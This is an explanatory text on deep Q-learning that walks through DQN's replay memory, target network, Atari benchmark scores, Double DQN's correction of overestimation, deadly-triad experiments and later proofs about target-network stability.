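In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Suppose the ball has just broken a brick worth 4 points. DQN clips every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, so r is 1. The target network's estimates for the four actions available on the next screen are 21.0, 20.6, 20.9 and 20.2. The target is therefore 1 + 0.99 × 21.0 = 21.79. These numbers are made up, but they are similar to the estimates Mnih and colleagues reported, which were about 17 while DQN was clearing the lowest bricks and about 21 when the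 ball was close to breaking through the wall.

Suppose the current network gives the chosen action a value of 20.0. The error is 1.79, and its square is 3.20. DQN also clips errors to between −1 and 1, so the update uses an error of 1:

w ← w + α × 1 × ∇Q(s,a; w)

This is the temporal-difference update for action values, with the clipped error instead of the full error. In practice, the agent combines the updates from all 32 transitions, and an optimiser called RMSProp rescales the step for each weight. Only the chosen action has a target, but the other outputs also change because they depend on the same hidden layers.

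The next screen looks much like this one, so its values shift as well. Suppose a few such updates raise both the estimate for the chosen action and the current network's values for the next screen by 0.1. The target network hasn't changed, so the target is still 21.79, and the error has fallen from 1.79 to 1.69. If the current network had computed the target, starting from the same values, the target would have risen to 1 + 0.99 × 21.1 = 21.889, and the error would have barely fallen, to 1.789.

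If the target network stayed fixed forever, the agent would never learn about rewards further in the future. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework that includes DQN's original settings, copies the current weights into the target network every 10,000 decisions, or about 11 minutes of play and 2,500 updates. At each copy, all the weight changes since the last one affect the targets at once.

### The instabilities behind each device

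Mnih and colleagues designed the replay memory and the target network to address three causes of instability. One is that successive screens are nearly identical. A minibatch of 32 consecutive transitions would cover about two seconds of play, and the network would fit those two seconds and get worse at the rest of the game. DQN instead samples each minibatch at random from 18 hours of stored play, which makes it much more varied.

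Another cause is that the data change whenever the policy does. The researchers give the example of an agent that rates moving left as its best action, so its experience soon comes mostly from the left side of the screen. If a few updates then make moving right look better, the new data come mostly from the right. This feedback can leave the weights stuck in a poor solution or make them diverge. The replay memory slows the change in the training data. After a sudden change of policy, 100,000 further decisions replace only a tenth of the stored transitions, so the network keeps training on data from both sides of the screen.

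Most of the transitions in the replay memory come from earlier policies, so the agent must learn off-policy, which is why DQN uses Q-learning. The memory was added for stability, but it also introduces off-policy learning, the third part of the deadly triad. The mismatch between the stored data and the current policy is probably much milder than in the two-state and seven-state counterexamples, because the transitions come from recent versions of the same agent, which mostly took the actions they rated highest. In the two-state example, by contrast, the agent might never train on the state that could correct its mistake.

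The target network addresses the third cause, which is that the targets move with the estimates. Between updates to the target network, training is ordinary regression with fixed targets. An older method, neural fitted Q-iteration, also fixed its targets, but it retrained a network from scratch hundreds of times, which was too slow for large networks. DQN keeps its weights and only partly fits each set of targets before moving on to the next.

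Scores vary enormously between games, and without reward clipping, the size of the updates would too. Clipping the rewards lets one learning rate work for every game. With a reward of at most 1 per decision, the discounted return can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in any game. But DQN then can't distinguish a large reward from a small one, so in Breakout it learns to break many bricks quickly, regardless of how many points each is worth. Error clipping leaves small errors unchanged and keeps large ones from changing the weights too much in one update.

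These explanations are plausible but unproven. The team supported them by switching off replay and the target network in turn, which lowered the scores.

### Scores on 49 games

Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on each game for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. At 60 frames a second, 50 million frames would last less than ten days, so they must have counted only the frames the agent saw. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a follow-up from DeepMind, gives the training length as 50 million steps, or 200 million console frames.

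They compared DQN with a professional games tester, with random play, and with the best earlier learning methods. The human-normalised score puts random play at 0% and the tester at 100%:

100 × (DQN − random) / (human − random)

DQN did better than the earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. Those methods were mostly linear, with features that people had designed for Atari, such as separate maps for each colour on the screen. DQN had to learn its features from the pixels. On the human scale, it reached more than 75% on 29 games, which the researchers described as a level comparable to the tester's. The follow-up paper lists the scores game by game, and these show how much the results varied:

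| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Enduro | 0 | 309.6 | 301.8 | 97% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
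| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

DQN matched or beat the tester on 23 games and reached 75% to 100% of the tester's level on another six. Its median score was 93.5%, but its mean was 241%. Almost half of that mean comes from Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout. In Video Pinball, the tester scored only about 1,000 points more than random play, so any decent score becomes a huge percentage. The median is a better guide to how DQN did on a typical game.

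The learned values also made sense in particular situations. In one Pong sequence, as the ball approached DQN's paddle, all the actions had values of around 0.7, a prediction that DQN would probably win the point. When the ball was so close that only moving up would reach it, the value of "up" stayed high while "down" fell to −0.9, close to the −1 reward for losing the point.

However, DQN's performance was unstable during training. Roderick and colleagues found that it could average over 400 points at Breakout and then, after much more training, only about 200. The original team dealt with this by testing the network at intervals and keeping the weights that scored best. The published scores therefore measure DQN's best play during training, not whether its value estimates settled.

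Roderick and colleagues explain how training can make the value estimates more accurate but the agent's play worse. Suppose two actions are truly worth 2 and 3, and the network estimates them at 0 and 1. Both estimates are off by 2, but the agent picks the right action. After more training, the estimates are 2 and 1. The first is now exact and the second is still off by 2, but the agent picks the wrong action. TD-Gammon could play well despite large errors because they were similar for all the moves it was comparing. In Breakout, the agent can often reach the ball in several ways, so the true values of its actions are very close and a small difference between their errors can change its choice.

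### Why Montezuma's Revenge defeated it

DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores an underground maze of ropes, ladders and skulls. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) estimates that the player needs about 70 decisions to reach the key in the first room. One wrong step along the way can kill the character, and random play almost never reaches the key.

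DQN cannot recover from this because a network that outputs zero for every action has zero loss when no transition in the memory contains a reward. Those values give the agent no reason to prefer any action, and training for longer doesn't help unless the agent happens to find the key. Discounting is not the main obstacle, since a reward 70 decisions away still keeps about half its value at γ = 0.99.

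In Private Eye, a detective game, discounting makes learning even harder. Lintunen and Machado estimate that the first major milestone, finding a gun, takes about 600 correct decisions. Discounting reduces a reward that far away to about a quarter of 1% of its value. Even an agent that had once found the gun would assign almost the same value to early actions that lead towards it as to those that don't.

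### How general DQN was

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) wrote in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN worked "out of the box" on all the games. The network design, learning algorithm and settings were the same for every game. The agent received the pixels, the score and the number of available actions, but was not told what each action did. Each game had its own network, so nothing learned in one game carried over to another.

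The researchers also chose the settings by an informal search on five games: Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider. This could have made the method look more general than it was. DQN passed the 75% mark on four of those five games and on 25 of the other 44, or 57%. It did somewhat better on the games used for tuning, but five is a small sample, and it clearly succeeded on many of the others too.

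During training, DQN also received the number of lives left from the emulator, in addition to the score, and treated each lost life as the end of an episode. Since most Atari games give only positive rewards, this in effect taught the agent to avoid dying. Roderick and colleagues trained DQN with and without this signal. In Breakout, the version without it learned more slowly but reached a similar average about halfway through training. In Seaquest, that version did significantly worse throughout.

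The comparison with a human depends heavily on who the human is. At Pong, the 2013 paper's expert lost by 3 points, while the 2015 tester won by about 9. The 2015 tester practised each game for about two hours and DQN played each for more than 900, but the tester already knew how balls bounce and what ladders are for. To match other conditions, the researchers turned the sound off for both and limited each game to five minutes. "Human-level" in these papers means the level of one person after a short practice. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead measures agents against world records, and reports that no agent had averaged even 80% of them.

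DQN's scores also depended on where each game started. An Atari emulator is deterministic, so an agent could in principle succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. The 2015 tests guarded against this by having the agent do nothing for a short random time at the start. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a harder test, in which the agent took over from 100 points in a human professional's games. In this test, DQN reached 75% of the human score on only 19 of the 49 games. Its score fell from 112% to 16% on Tutankham and from 70% to below random play on Asterix. A version of DQN that gathered experience from 100 copies of the game in parallel reached 75% on 25 games from the same starts, possibly because it had seen more states in training.

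### Atari scores since DQN

For several years, researchers mostly improved on DQN by adding to it. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six additions. For example, it replayed transitions with large errors more often, counted several steps of real reward before bootstrapping, and predicted the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. On Asterix, DQN scored 4,359 in the paper's comparison and Rainbow scored 428,200. But most agents still did poorly on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Solaris and Skiing.

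Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard set (DeepMind, 2020). It learned values for a family of policies, some of which explored much more than others. It needed 90 billion frames, 450 times as many as DQN used. Its successor, MEME, reached superhuman performance within the usual 200 million frames by using a larger network and training more on each piece of experience.

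*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) achieved much of this progress on a desktop computer. Its agent, BTR, added six more improvements to Rainbow and trained on a game in under 12 hours. Performance was measured by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, leaving out extreme ones such as Video Pinball's. Over 60 games, BTR scored 7.4 times the human level, compared with 1.9 times for Rainbow. BTR equalled or beat the human level on 52 games, though it still did poorly on Montezuma's Revenge. MEME and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains on imagined play, both reached 9.6 times the human level, but they need far more computing power. Removing BTR's deeper convolutional network lowered its score more than removing any other component.

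These scores cannot be compared directly with those from 2015, because the tests have become stricter. The emulator now sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, and many researchers no longer tell the agent when it loses a life. Clark and colleagues list a DQN score of 92 on Breakout, compared with 401 in the original paper.

Much of DQN's design is still in use. The experiments in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use the same three convolutional layers and 512 units, a memory of a million transitions, minibatches of 32, and a target network that copies the weights every 10,000 decisions. Researchers are also still improving Q-learning. *Short-to-Long* (2026) changes how a recent Q-learning agent learns long-term values. The change raised the agent's score on 40 of 57 games, though the median gain was a modest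 5 or so percentage points on the human-normalised scale.

Newer agents have also narrowed the gap in practice time. A common test allows 100,000 decisions per game, or just under two hours of play, which is about as much practice as the human tester compared with DQN in 2015 had. *Bigger, Better, Faster*, from 2023, reported human-level performance over 26 games on this test. Results on individual games remain uneven. After this much play, the Q-learning agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored 75 at Boxing, compared with the tester's 4.3, but only 17 at Breakout, where the tester scored 32.

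The games that DQN played badly are still hard for agents that learn from a single stream of play. In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado introduced Wayfarer, which learns longer behaviours, such as crossing a room, and can choose each one as a single action. It finds these behaviours without any reward from the game. It learns a map that places screens close together if they occur close together in time, then trains itself to travel across that map. In Private Eye, one of these behaviours took the detective all the way to the gun after 6% of the training.

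Wayfarer still uses Q-learning, a replay memory and a target network. On ten of the hardest games, it had the best overall results of any single-stream agent and roughly matched DreamerV3. Its largest gains were in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its median score was 69% of the human level. In Pitfall!, it learned to leap over holes and cross a deadly puddle, but neither it nor any agent it was compared with finished with a positive score.

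## Controlled experiments on what keeps deep Q-learning stable

Mnih and colleagues tested their explanations of replay and the target network by training DQN with each device switched on or off. They ran all four combinations on five games for 10 million frames, a fifth of the full training. They tried three learning rates, tested each network every 250,000 frames and reported the best average score. In a separate comparison, they kept both devices but replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 6*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, lists the scores together:

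| Game | Neither device | Target network only | Replay only | Both | Linear network with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 3 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 | 62 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 | 2,345 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 656 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 301 |

Replay mattered more than the target network. Replay alone scored higher than the target network alone in every game except Seaquest, and in Breakout the scores were 241 and 10. Adding the target network to replay raised the score by between 21% and 82% in four games, and by a factor of 3.5 in Seaquest. In all five games, using both raised the score by more than the sum of their separate gains.

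Without either device, the deep network hardly learned to play some of the games. It scored close to random play in Breakout and River Raid, where random play scores 1.7 and 1,339. The linear network with both devices beat it in three games and did about equally well in the other two. With both devices, the deep network scored between 3 and 100 times as much as the linear one. The deep network was therefore better only when its training was kept stable.

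It is less clear why replay helped so much. Mixing old and new transitions makes each minibatch more varied, but replay also lets the agent learn from the same transition several times. Brunskill gives an example in which a rover moves along a row of squares from square 3 to square 2 to square 1, then collects a reward of 1. With a step size of 1 and no discounting, TD learning gives square 1 a value of 1 and leaves the others at 0. If the agent then replays the move from square 2 to square 1, followed by the move from square 3 to square 2, all three squares have a value of 1. The values are stored in a table, so learning was already stable, and replay helped only by letting the agent learn more from the same experience. Either more varied minibatches or repeated learning from the same transitions would improve DQN's scores after 10 million frames.

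The experiment measured scores, not value estimates, so a low score could mean either divergence or slow learning. Apart from the learning rate, all versions used the settings chosen for the complete system, which probably put the reduced versions at a disadvantage.

### Overestimation and Double DQN

A target network delays errors in the targets but does not remove the bias caused by the maximum in Q-learning. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 10, and the estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 11 in three cases out of four, so it averages 10.5. Q-learning uses the larger estimate in its target, and the resulting upward error is called overestimation bias.

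The bias tends to grow with the number of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* gives a formula for m equally good actions whose errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1:

average overestimate = (m − 1)/(m + 1)

This is 0.33 for two actions, 0.6 for Breakout's four and 0.89 for the 18 actions of the largest Atari games. The errors need not be random. If the estimates for equally good actions are right on average but not all exact, at least one is too high, and so the maximum is too high.

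Bootstrapping can turn a small bias into a large one. In an endless game where taking the maximum adds 0.5 at every state, each target includes that 0.5 plus any overestimate already in the next state's value, both discounted by γ. With γ = 0.99, the total bias B settles at 49.5, the solution to B = 0.99 × (B + 0.5). Unlike the errors that TD-Gammon tolerated, this bias can differ between the actions being compared, so it can change which one looks best.

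Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced for tables of values in 2010, uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. In the example with two actions, suppose a second pair of estimates has its own independent errors. If we choose an action using the first pair, the second pair's estimate for that action is still equally likely to be 9 or 11, so it averages 10 and the bias is gone.

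DQN already has a second set of estimates in its target network. Double DQN chooses the next action with the current network and values it with the target network:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a\*; w⁻), where a\* is the action with the largest Q(s′, a; w)

In the earlier Breakout example, the target network's highest value was 21.0, so DQN's target was 1 + 0.99 × 21.0 = 21.79. If the current network gives its highest value to a different action, which the target network scores at 20.9, Double DQN's target is 1 + 0.99 × 20.9 = 21.69. The correction is only partial because the target network is an older copy of the current network and shares many of its errors. Immediately after each copy, the two networks are identical and the method reverts to ordinary Q-learning.

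Van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver compared DQN's estimates with the discounted rewards that its best policies collected. DQN overestimated its values in all 49 games. With no other change to the settings, Double DQN raised the median human-normalised score from 93.5% to 114.7%. When the agent took over from points in a human's games, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%, and to 116.7% after some tuning, which included copying the target network a third as often. Among individual games, Asterix rose from 70% to 180% and Road Runner from 233% to 617%, but Centipede fell from 63% to 21%.

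The training curves for Asterix and Wizard of Wor are the best evidence that overestimation hurt DQN's performance. In both games, DQN's scores dropped as its value estimates rose sharply, while Double DQN's estimates and scores stayed much steadier. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation had caused this instability, even though it looked like the divergence that theorists had predicted for off-policy learning. However, Double DQN changes the targets that feed back into the network, so its success does not rule out a contribution from the deadly triad.

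### Varying each part of the deadly triad

Van Hasselt and colleagues (2018) tested that contribution by treating each part of the triad as a matter of degree. They varied bootstrapping by using targets with one, three or ten steps of observed reward before the value estimate, and they varied the function approximator by using four sizes of network. They varied how far the training data departed from the agent's own behaviour by changing how strongly replay favoured transitions with large errors. At the strongest setting, a transition with twice the error of another was four times as likely to be chosen.

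The experiments also compared four ways of computing the target. Plain Q-learning uses the current network both to choose the next action and to value it. Target Q-learning, which is DQN's method, uses the target network for both. Double Q-learning chooses the action with the current network and values it with the target network. Inverse double Q-learning chooses with the target network and values with the current one, so it reduces overestimation but still takes its values from the network being trained.

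The researchers tested seven kinds of replay, made up of three levels of prioritisation, each with and without a correction for the uneven sampling, plus ordinary uniform replay. Combined with three target lengths, four network sizes and four target rules, these made 336 settings. The team ran each setting three times on each of 57 games, for more than 57,000 runs in all. Each run lasted about 20 million console frames, a tenth of DQN's full training.

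As in the original DQN, no true value could exceed 100, so the researchers called any larger estimate soft divergence. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning and 33% with inverse double Q-learning. Target and double Q-learning were the most stable, and double Q-learning showed soft divergence in about 10% of runs at every network size. Both remedies therefore helped, since inverse double Q-learning cut the rate by almost half without taking its values from a separate network, and the rules that took their values from one cut it further.

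For plain Q-learning, the parts of the triad had these effects, averaged over the other settings:

| Part of the triad | Change | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | From one-step to ten-step targets | 94% → 21% |
| Function approximation | From small to larger networks | 53% → 67% |
| Off-policy data | From uniform to heavily prioritised replay | 52% → 77% |

Ten-step targets have a remarkably large effect. A ten-step target multiplies the value estimate by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, compared with 0.99 for a one-step target. In the two-state example from the 1990s, with training only on the first state, this would slow the divergence by less than a fifth. The observed effect may be larger partly because ten real rewards also give the network more information about the correct value. The drawback is that those rewards result from the actions of older policies, including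 random moves, whereas Q-learning is supposed to estimate the value of the best actions.

Stronger prioritisation made even double Q-learning less stable, raising its rate of instability from 2% to 23%. So off-policy data remained a risk even when the agent used a separate target network and reduced overestimation.

### The surprise about network size

Larger networks diverged more often than smaller ones under plain Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite, because larger networks should be able to distinguish between states and so behave more like a table.

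Overestimation is a plausible explanation. In a demonstration from the Double DQN paper, researchers fitted a polynomial to the exact true values of each of ten equally good actions at a few states. A more flexible polynomial passed through all of these points but was further off between them, so the maximum over the ten actions was also further off. A larger network might likewise fit its training data better and make bigger errors elsewhere. Network size made no consistent difference to double Q-learning, which fits with this, but the study did not test the explanation directly.

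Soft divergence generally went with poor scores, but some plain Q-learning runs scored reasonably well even with estimates of around 1,000, ten times the highest possible true value. Apparently, these runs overestimated all actions by similar amounts, so they still ranked the actions roughly correctly. Larger networks also complicated the pattern, because they produced both the best scores and, under plain Q-learning, the most unrealistic estimates.

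The best setting combined plain Q-learning without a target network, ten-step targets, a large network and uniform replay. After a tenth of DQN's training, its median score over the 57 games was about 75% of the human level. Some of that score was probably luck, because this was the best of 336 settings, but the result shows that a target network is not always necessary when the agent bootstraps less.

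No run diverged without limit. Estimates often climbed above a million early in training and then fell below 100, much as they did in the two-state example once it had a second adjustable parameter. This is encouraging, but the test for unlimited growth was weak because it counted only runs in which the arithmetic broke down, and ordinary computer arithmetic can represent numbers up to about 10³⁸. The researchers also used the Adam optimiser, which rescales updates so that a weight rarely moves by much more than the step size, here 0.0001, however large the error, whereas every step in the two-state example grows with the error.

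The threshold for soft divergence is also lenient. Realistic values in most games are far below 100, so a run could overestimate them severalfold without counting as soft divergence.

### A feedback loop that stops at 100

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, argue that overestimation from noisy maxima cannot explain all the instability. They describe another loop, which starts with a reward. Suppose the agent moves left and earns a point. Training raises the value of "left" on the screen before the move. The next screen looks almost the same, and the network uses the same output weights for "left" on both screens, so the value of "left" rises there too. "Left" is then more likely to have the highest value on the next screen, which raises the target for the original move.

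If the agent repeatedly replays this one transition and always selects the same action, the value approaches r/(1 − γ). With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 100, which is the threshold for soft divergence. The loop could therefore produce badly inflated values but not, by itself, estimates of a million. Estimates that large arise only if the next state's value rises faster than the current state's, as in the two-state example.

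As evidence, Chen and colleagues counted how often the action rated highest on the next screen matched the action just taken in Alien, an Atari maze game. The two matched well more often than they would by chance among 18 actions. This fits their account, but moving through a maze often means holding the joystick in one direction for several decisions, so an agent with accurate values would show some of the same pattern.

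### Small problems with known answers

On Atari, nobody can compute the true best values, so it is hard to tell which kind of error caused a bad estimate. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) avoided this difficulty in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* by using eight small problems, such as grid mazes and a simplified pendulum, for which they could calculate every true value. They trained networks with two hidden layers by fitted Q-iteration, which computes a set of targets, fits the network to them and repeats. In the lecture slides *DQN and Atari Games*, Parr (2025) describes DQN's replay memory and target network as steps towards this method.

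Fu and colleagues started with a version of Q-learning that had no sampling error. It computed exact targets for every state and action and weighted them equally. They then added back the difficulties of real learning, first by training on samples and then by drawing the samples from a replay memory. Later they checked whether the main trends held in four simulated robot-control tasks.

Divergence occurred in only 0.9% of the experiments. The 61% found on Atari is consistent with this because it includes runs whose estimates were too high for a while and then recovered. The Atari study never observed unbounded divergence, which is the closer comparison.

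Because the true values were known, the researchers could measure how far the learned values were from them, and how close the same network could come when fitted to them directly. The difference between these two errors is the error added by bootstrapping. This added error was large for small networks, which also earned lower returns, and much smaller for large ones. A large network can fit almost any set of targets, so each round of fitting comes close to the exact update for a table of values, which provably converges.

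This supports the reasoning behind van Hasselt and colleagues' failed prediction about network size. When there is no sampling error, larger networks do behave more like tables. With sampled data, Fu and colleagues found that networks could overfit, matching the sampled targets but losing accuracy elsewhere. Stopping each round of fitting early, at a point chosen using the known true values, improved the results. An agent on Atari learns entirely from samples, which may be why larger networks improved scores there but did not make the value estimates more stable.

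Other results challenge the usual explanations of why DQN's stabilizing techniques work. In the controlled experiments, neither moving targets nor data that shift with the policy were associated with worse performance, although Mnih and colleagues had blamed instability partly on both. Training on the current policy's own data was not always best. Data that covered more states and actions more evenly generally worked better, even when the distribution changed a great deal during training.

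Broad training data could explain part of replay's success. It could also explain why heavy prioritisation, which concentrates training on a small part of the memory, did harm on Atari. But broad data don't guarantee stability, since Baird's counterexample diverges even when training covers all seven states equally. These experiments also used fitted Q-iteration, which holds its targets fixed during each round, so they are weak evidence about agents whose targets change after every update.

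### Training without a target network or replay

If divergence comes from training on one state and accidentally changing others, it should be possible to cancel the side effects directly. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, tried this. For small steps, they showed that an average update changes the whole list of action values approximately as follows:

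new Q = Q + αKD(TQ − Q)

TQ is the list of targets, and D records how often each pair of state and action appears in the training data. K is a grid of numbers that shows how training on one pair changes the value of every other pair. These terms represent the three parts of the triad. Because they are multiplied together, a problem with one can magnify a problem with another.

They also derived conditions that guarantee the update brings the values closer to the right ones when K is held constant. One condition is that the combined side effects on any pair, weighted by how often the other pairs appear in the data, are at most (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of the direct effect of training on that pair, or about 0.5% at γ = 0.99. The researchers call this requirement extremely restrictive, but training that violates it will not necessarily diverge.

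Their algorithm, PreQN, computes K for each minibatch and uses it to cancel the side effects between values, so that each value in the minibatch moves towards its own target. It was stable on simulated robot-control tasks without a target network, and it performed close to or above the best methods of the time. Computing and inverting K adds a lot of computation to each update, which makes PreQN less appealing for large networks.

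Layer normalisation restrains the side effects with less computation. For each input, it rescales a layer's outputs so that their average is 0 and their spread is 1. The features of different states then have roughly the same overall size. In the two-state example, the target rose faster than the estimate because the second state's feature was twice as large as the first's. When two states have features of equal size, an update to the final layer that raises one state's value can't raise the other's by more. After discounting, the target rises more slowly than the estimate, and the error shrinks.

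In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) built an agent called PQN around this idea. It plays many copies of a game in parallel and trains on their transitions as they arrive, without a target network or a large replay memory. Everything runs on a single graphics processor, where a large replay memory would take up most of the space. PQN was competitive with Rainbow on Atari and trained up to 50 times faster than a traditional DQN.

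The researchers also proved that TD learning with layer normalisation and a penalty on large weights can converge off-policy without DQN's replay buffer or target network. The proof requires step sizes that shrink over time and weights that stay within fixed limits. It guarantees that the weights settle, but the resulting value estimates may still be wrong. On Baird's counterexample, PQN converged, while versions without this regularisation failed to.

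PQN's success is consistent with DQN's own experiment, in which removing both the replay memory and the target network reduced the Breakout score from 317 to 3, because PQN replaces much of what they did. It learns from transitions in many parallel games, which are varied, as a random sample from a replay memory would be. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), which builds on PQN with a new design for the layers that process the screen, notes that PQN's targets also include several steps of observed reward, which reduces bootstrapping. In the 2018 study, including these extra steps stabilised plain Q-learning more than any other change.

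DQN's experiment therefore measured how much replay and the target network contributed to one design, and those figures do not apply to an agent with normalised layers and longer targets. PQN does not make replay obsolete. Running many copies of an Atari game is easy, but a physical robot produces a single stream of experience, and storing that experience is still the simplest way to assemble a varied minibatch.

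## Later proofs: what target networks and very wide networks guarantee

When DQN appeared, no one had proved that a target network would keep value estimates from diverging. Rawat notes that theory in reinforcement learning often trails practice by years, and most proofs about target networks date from 2019 or later. They all need extra conditions, and the two-state example shows why.

In that example, state 1 has the value w, state 2 has the value 2w, state 1 leads to state 2, and every reward is zero. Suppose the agent trains only on state 1 and fits its targets completely before each refresh of the target network. If the target network's weight is w⁻, the target is 2γw⁻, so fitting it sets w to 2γw⁻. At γ = 0.99, each refresh multiplies w by 1.98, and a weight that starts at 1 reaches about 926 after 10 refreshes.

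Stopping each fit early slows the growth of w but doesn't prevent it, whatever the refresh period. With a step size of 0.1 and 50 updates between refreshes, those 50 updates multiply w by 1.97, compared with 107 without a target network.

Suppose instead that the agent trains on both states equally often. State 2 leads back to itself, so both targets are 2γw⁻, and the agent looks for the w that minimises:

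(w − 2γw⁻)² + (2w − 2γw⁻)²

The answer is w = (6γ/5)w⁻. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy found the same factor, 6γ/5, for exact least-squares fitting in 1996. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 1.188, so w still diverges. It shrinks only if less than about 4% of the data come from state 1, and ordinary TD learning with small steps has the same threshold. Kang works through a version in which 99% of the data come from state 1, and also finds that a target network does not prevent divergence.

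On Baird's counterexample, however, a target network does work. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) tested this in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, using a step size of 0.01 and different refresh periods. The weights diverged when the agent refreshed the target after every update, and more slowly when it refreshed after every 5 or 10. They converged with 500 or more updates between refreshes.

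Long refresh periods allow nearly complete fitting, which works in Baird's example because its features can match any table of values. In the two-state example with equal sampling, even the best fit leaves state 1 0.79w⁻ below its target and state 2 0.40w⁻ above. These errors grow in proportion to the weight, so each refresh can add more error than the discount removes.

### Limiting the values or the weights

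One remedy is to limit the values used in the targets. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022) proved in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* that this stabilises Q-learning with linear features. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so their algorithm truncates the target network's estimates at that limit. This also limits the error that each fit can add.

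The theorem requires a policy that tries every action in every state and keeps reaching all the states. More refreshes, longer fits and smaller steps then remove all error except that caused by the limits of the features, which the bound multiplies by 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the step size must be below 1/1,300,000, and smaller still if some combination of features varies little in the data.

Truncation prevents unlimited growth, but the values can still be wrong. In the two-state example with equal sampling and a limit of 100, w grows from any positive start until state 2's estimate passes 100. Both targets are then 99, the best fit is w = 59.4, and w stays there, even though w = 0 would give the correct values exactly. The theorem allows this because its last term depends on the worst-case error in fitting the targets, taken over all estimates within the limit. That error can be large even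 if the features can express the true values.

Chen and colleagues also discuss a two-state problem in which the agent chooses where to go next. A single weight w again represents all the values. The four combinations of state and action have features of 1, 2, 2 and 4, and each reward equals its feature. For positive w, each complete fit changes w to 1 + (6γ/5)w, so Q-learning diverges at γ = 0.99 with or without a target network. At this γ, no value of w stays the same after a complete fit.

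Truncation creates such a value. When the limit is 400, which is the largest true value in this problem, w settles at about 126. The four estimates then range from 126 to 504, while the true values all lie between 395 and 400. The estimates still rank the actions correctly in both states, and the truncated algorithm also learned the best policy in Chen and colleagues' simulation.

As Chen and colleagues point out, DQN clips the whole TD error rather than truncating in this way, and clipping the error does not limit how large the values can become over many updates.

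*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) limits the weights instead. Each update also subtracts αηw from the weights w, where α is the step size and η is the penalty strength. The target weights move slowly towards the current weights, and two caps keep the target weights from growing too large. The weights provably converge off-policy if the value function is linear in its features, the features are small enough relative to the penalty, and the step sizes shrink at suitable rates.

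In the original two-state example with equal sampling, w shrinks once η exceeds 0.47. A penalty that large can make other estimates badly wrong. A single state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and leads back to itself has a true value of 100 at γ = 0.99, but the method learns 1/(1 − γ + η), or about 2. Chen and colleagues object that the method in effect solves a problem with a much smaller discount factor, and so gets the wrong values even when each state has its own entry in a table. But Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on their method's error, whereas the solution of ordinary off-policy TD learning can be arbitrarily far from the true values.

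### How long to wait between refreshes

Fellows and colleagues' theorem covers nonlinear approximators and off-policy data, but only for the values of a fixed policy. They find that a target network adds no stability if the step sizes shrink towards zero, as in the classical proofs. With very small steps, the weights barely move between refreshes, so k updates towards a frozen target have almost the same effect as k ordinary updates.

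With a fixed step size α, the refresh period does matter. If the agent makes k updates between refreshes, each refresh multiplies the expected error by at most:

F + (1 − αλ)ᵏ⁻¹ (T + F)

T is the largest factor by which one ordinary TD update can multiply the error, and F is the largest factor for a complete fit. The number λ measures how steeply the fitting error rises in its flattest direction, so when λ is small, some combination of weights is slow to fit. The formula also assumes that the steps are small enough for the fitting to converge. Sampling noise adds a further error, which smaller steps reduce.

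Suppose T is 1.5, F is 0.85 and α is 0.1, so ordinary TD updates might diverge but complete fits would not. If λ is 1, the factor falls below 1 when the agent makes at least 28 updates between refreshes. If λ is 0.01, the agent needs about 2,750 updates. DQN makes 2,500 updates between refreshes, but nobody knows T, F and λ for an Atari network.

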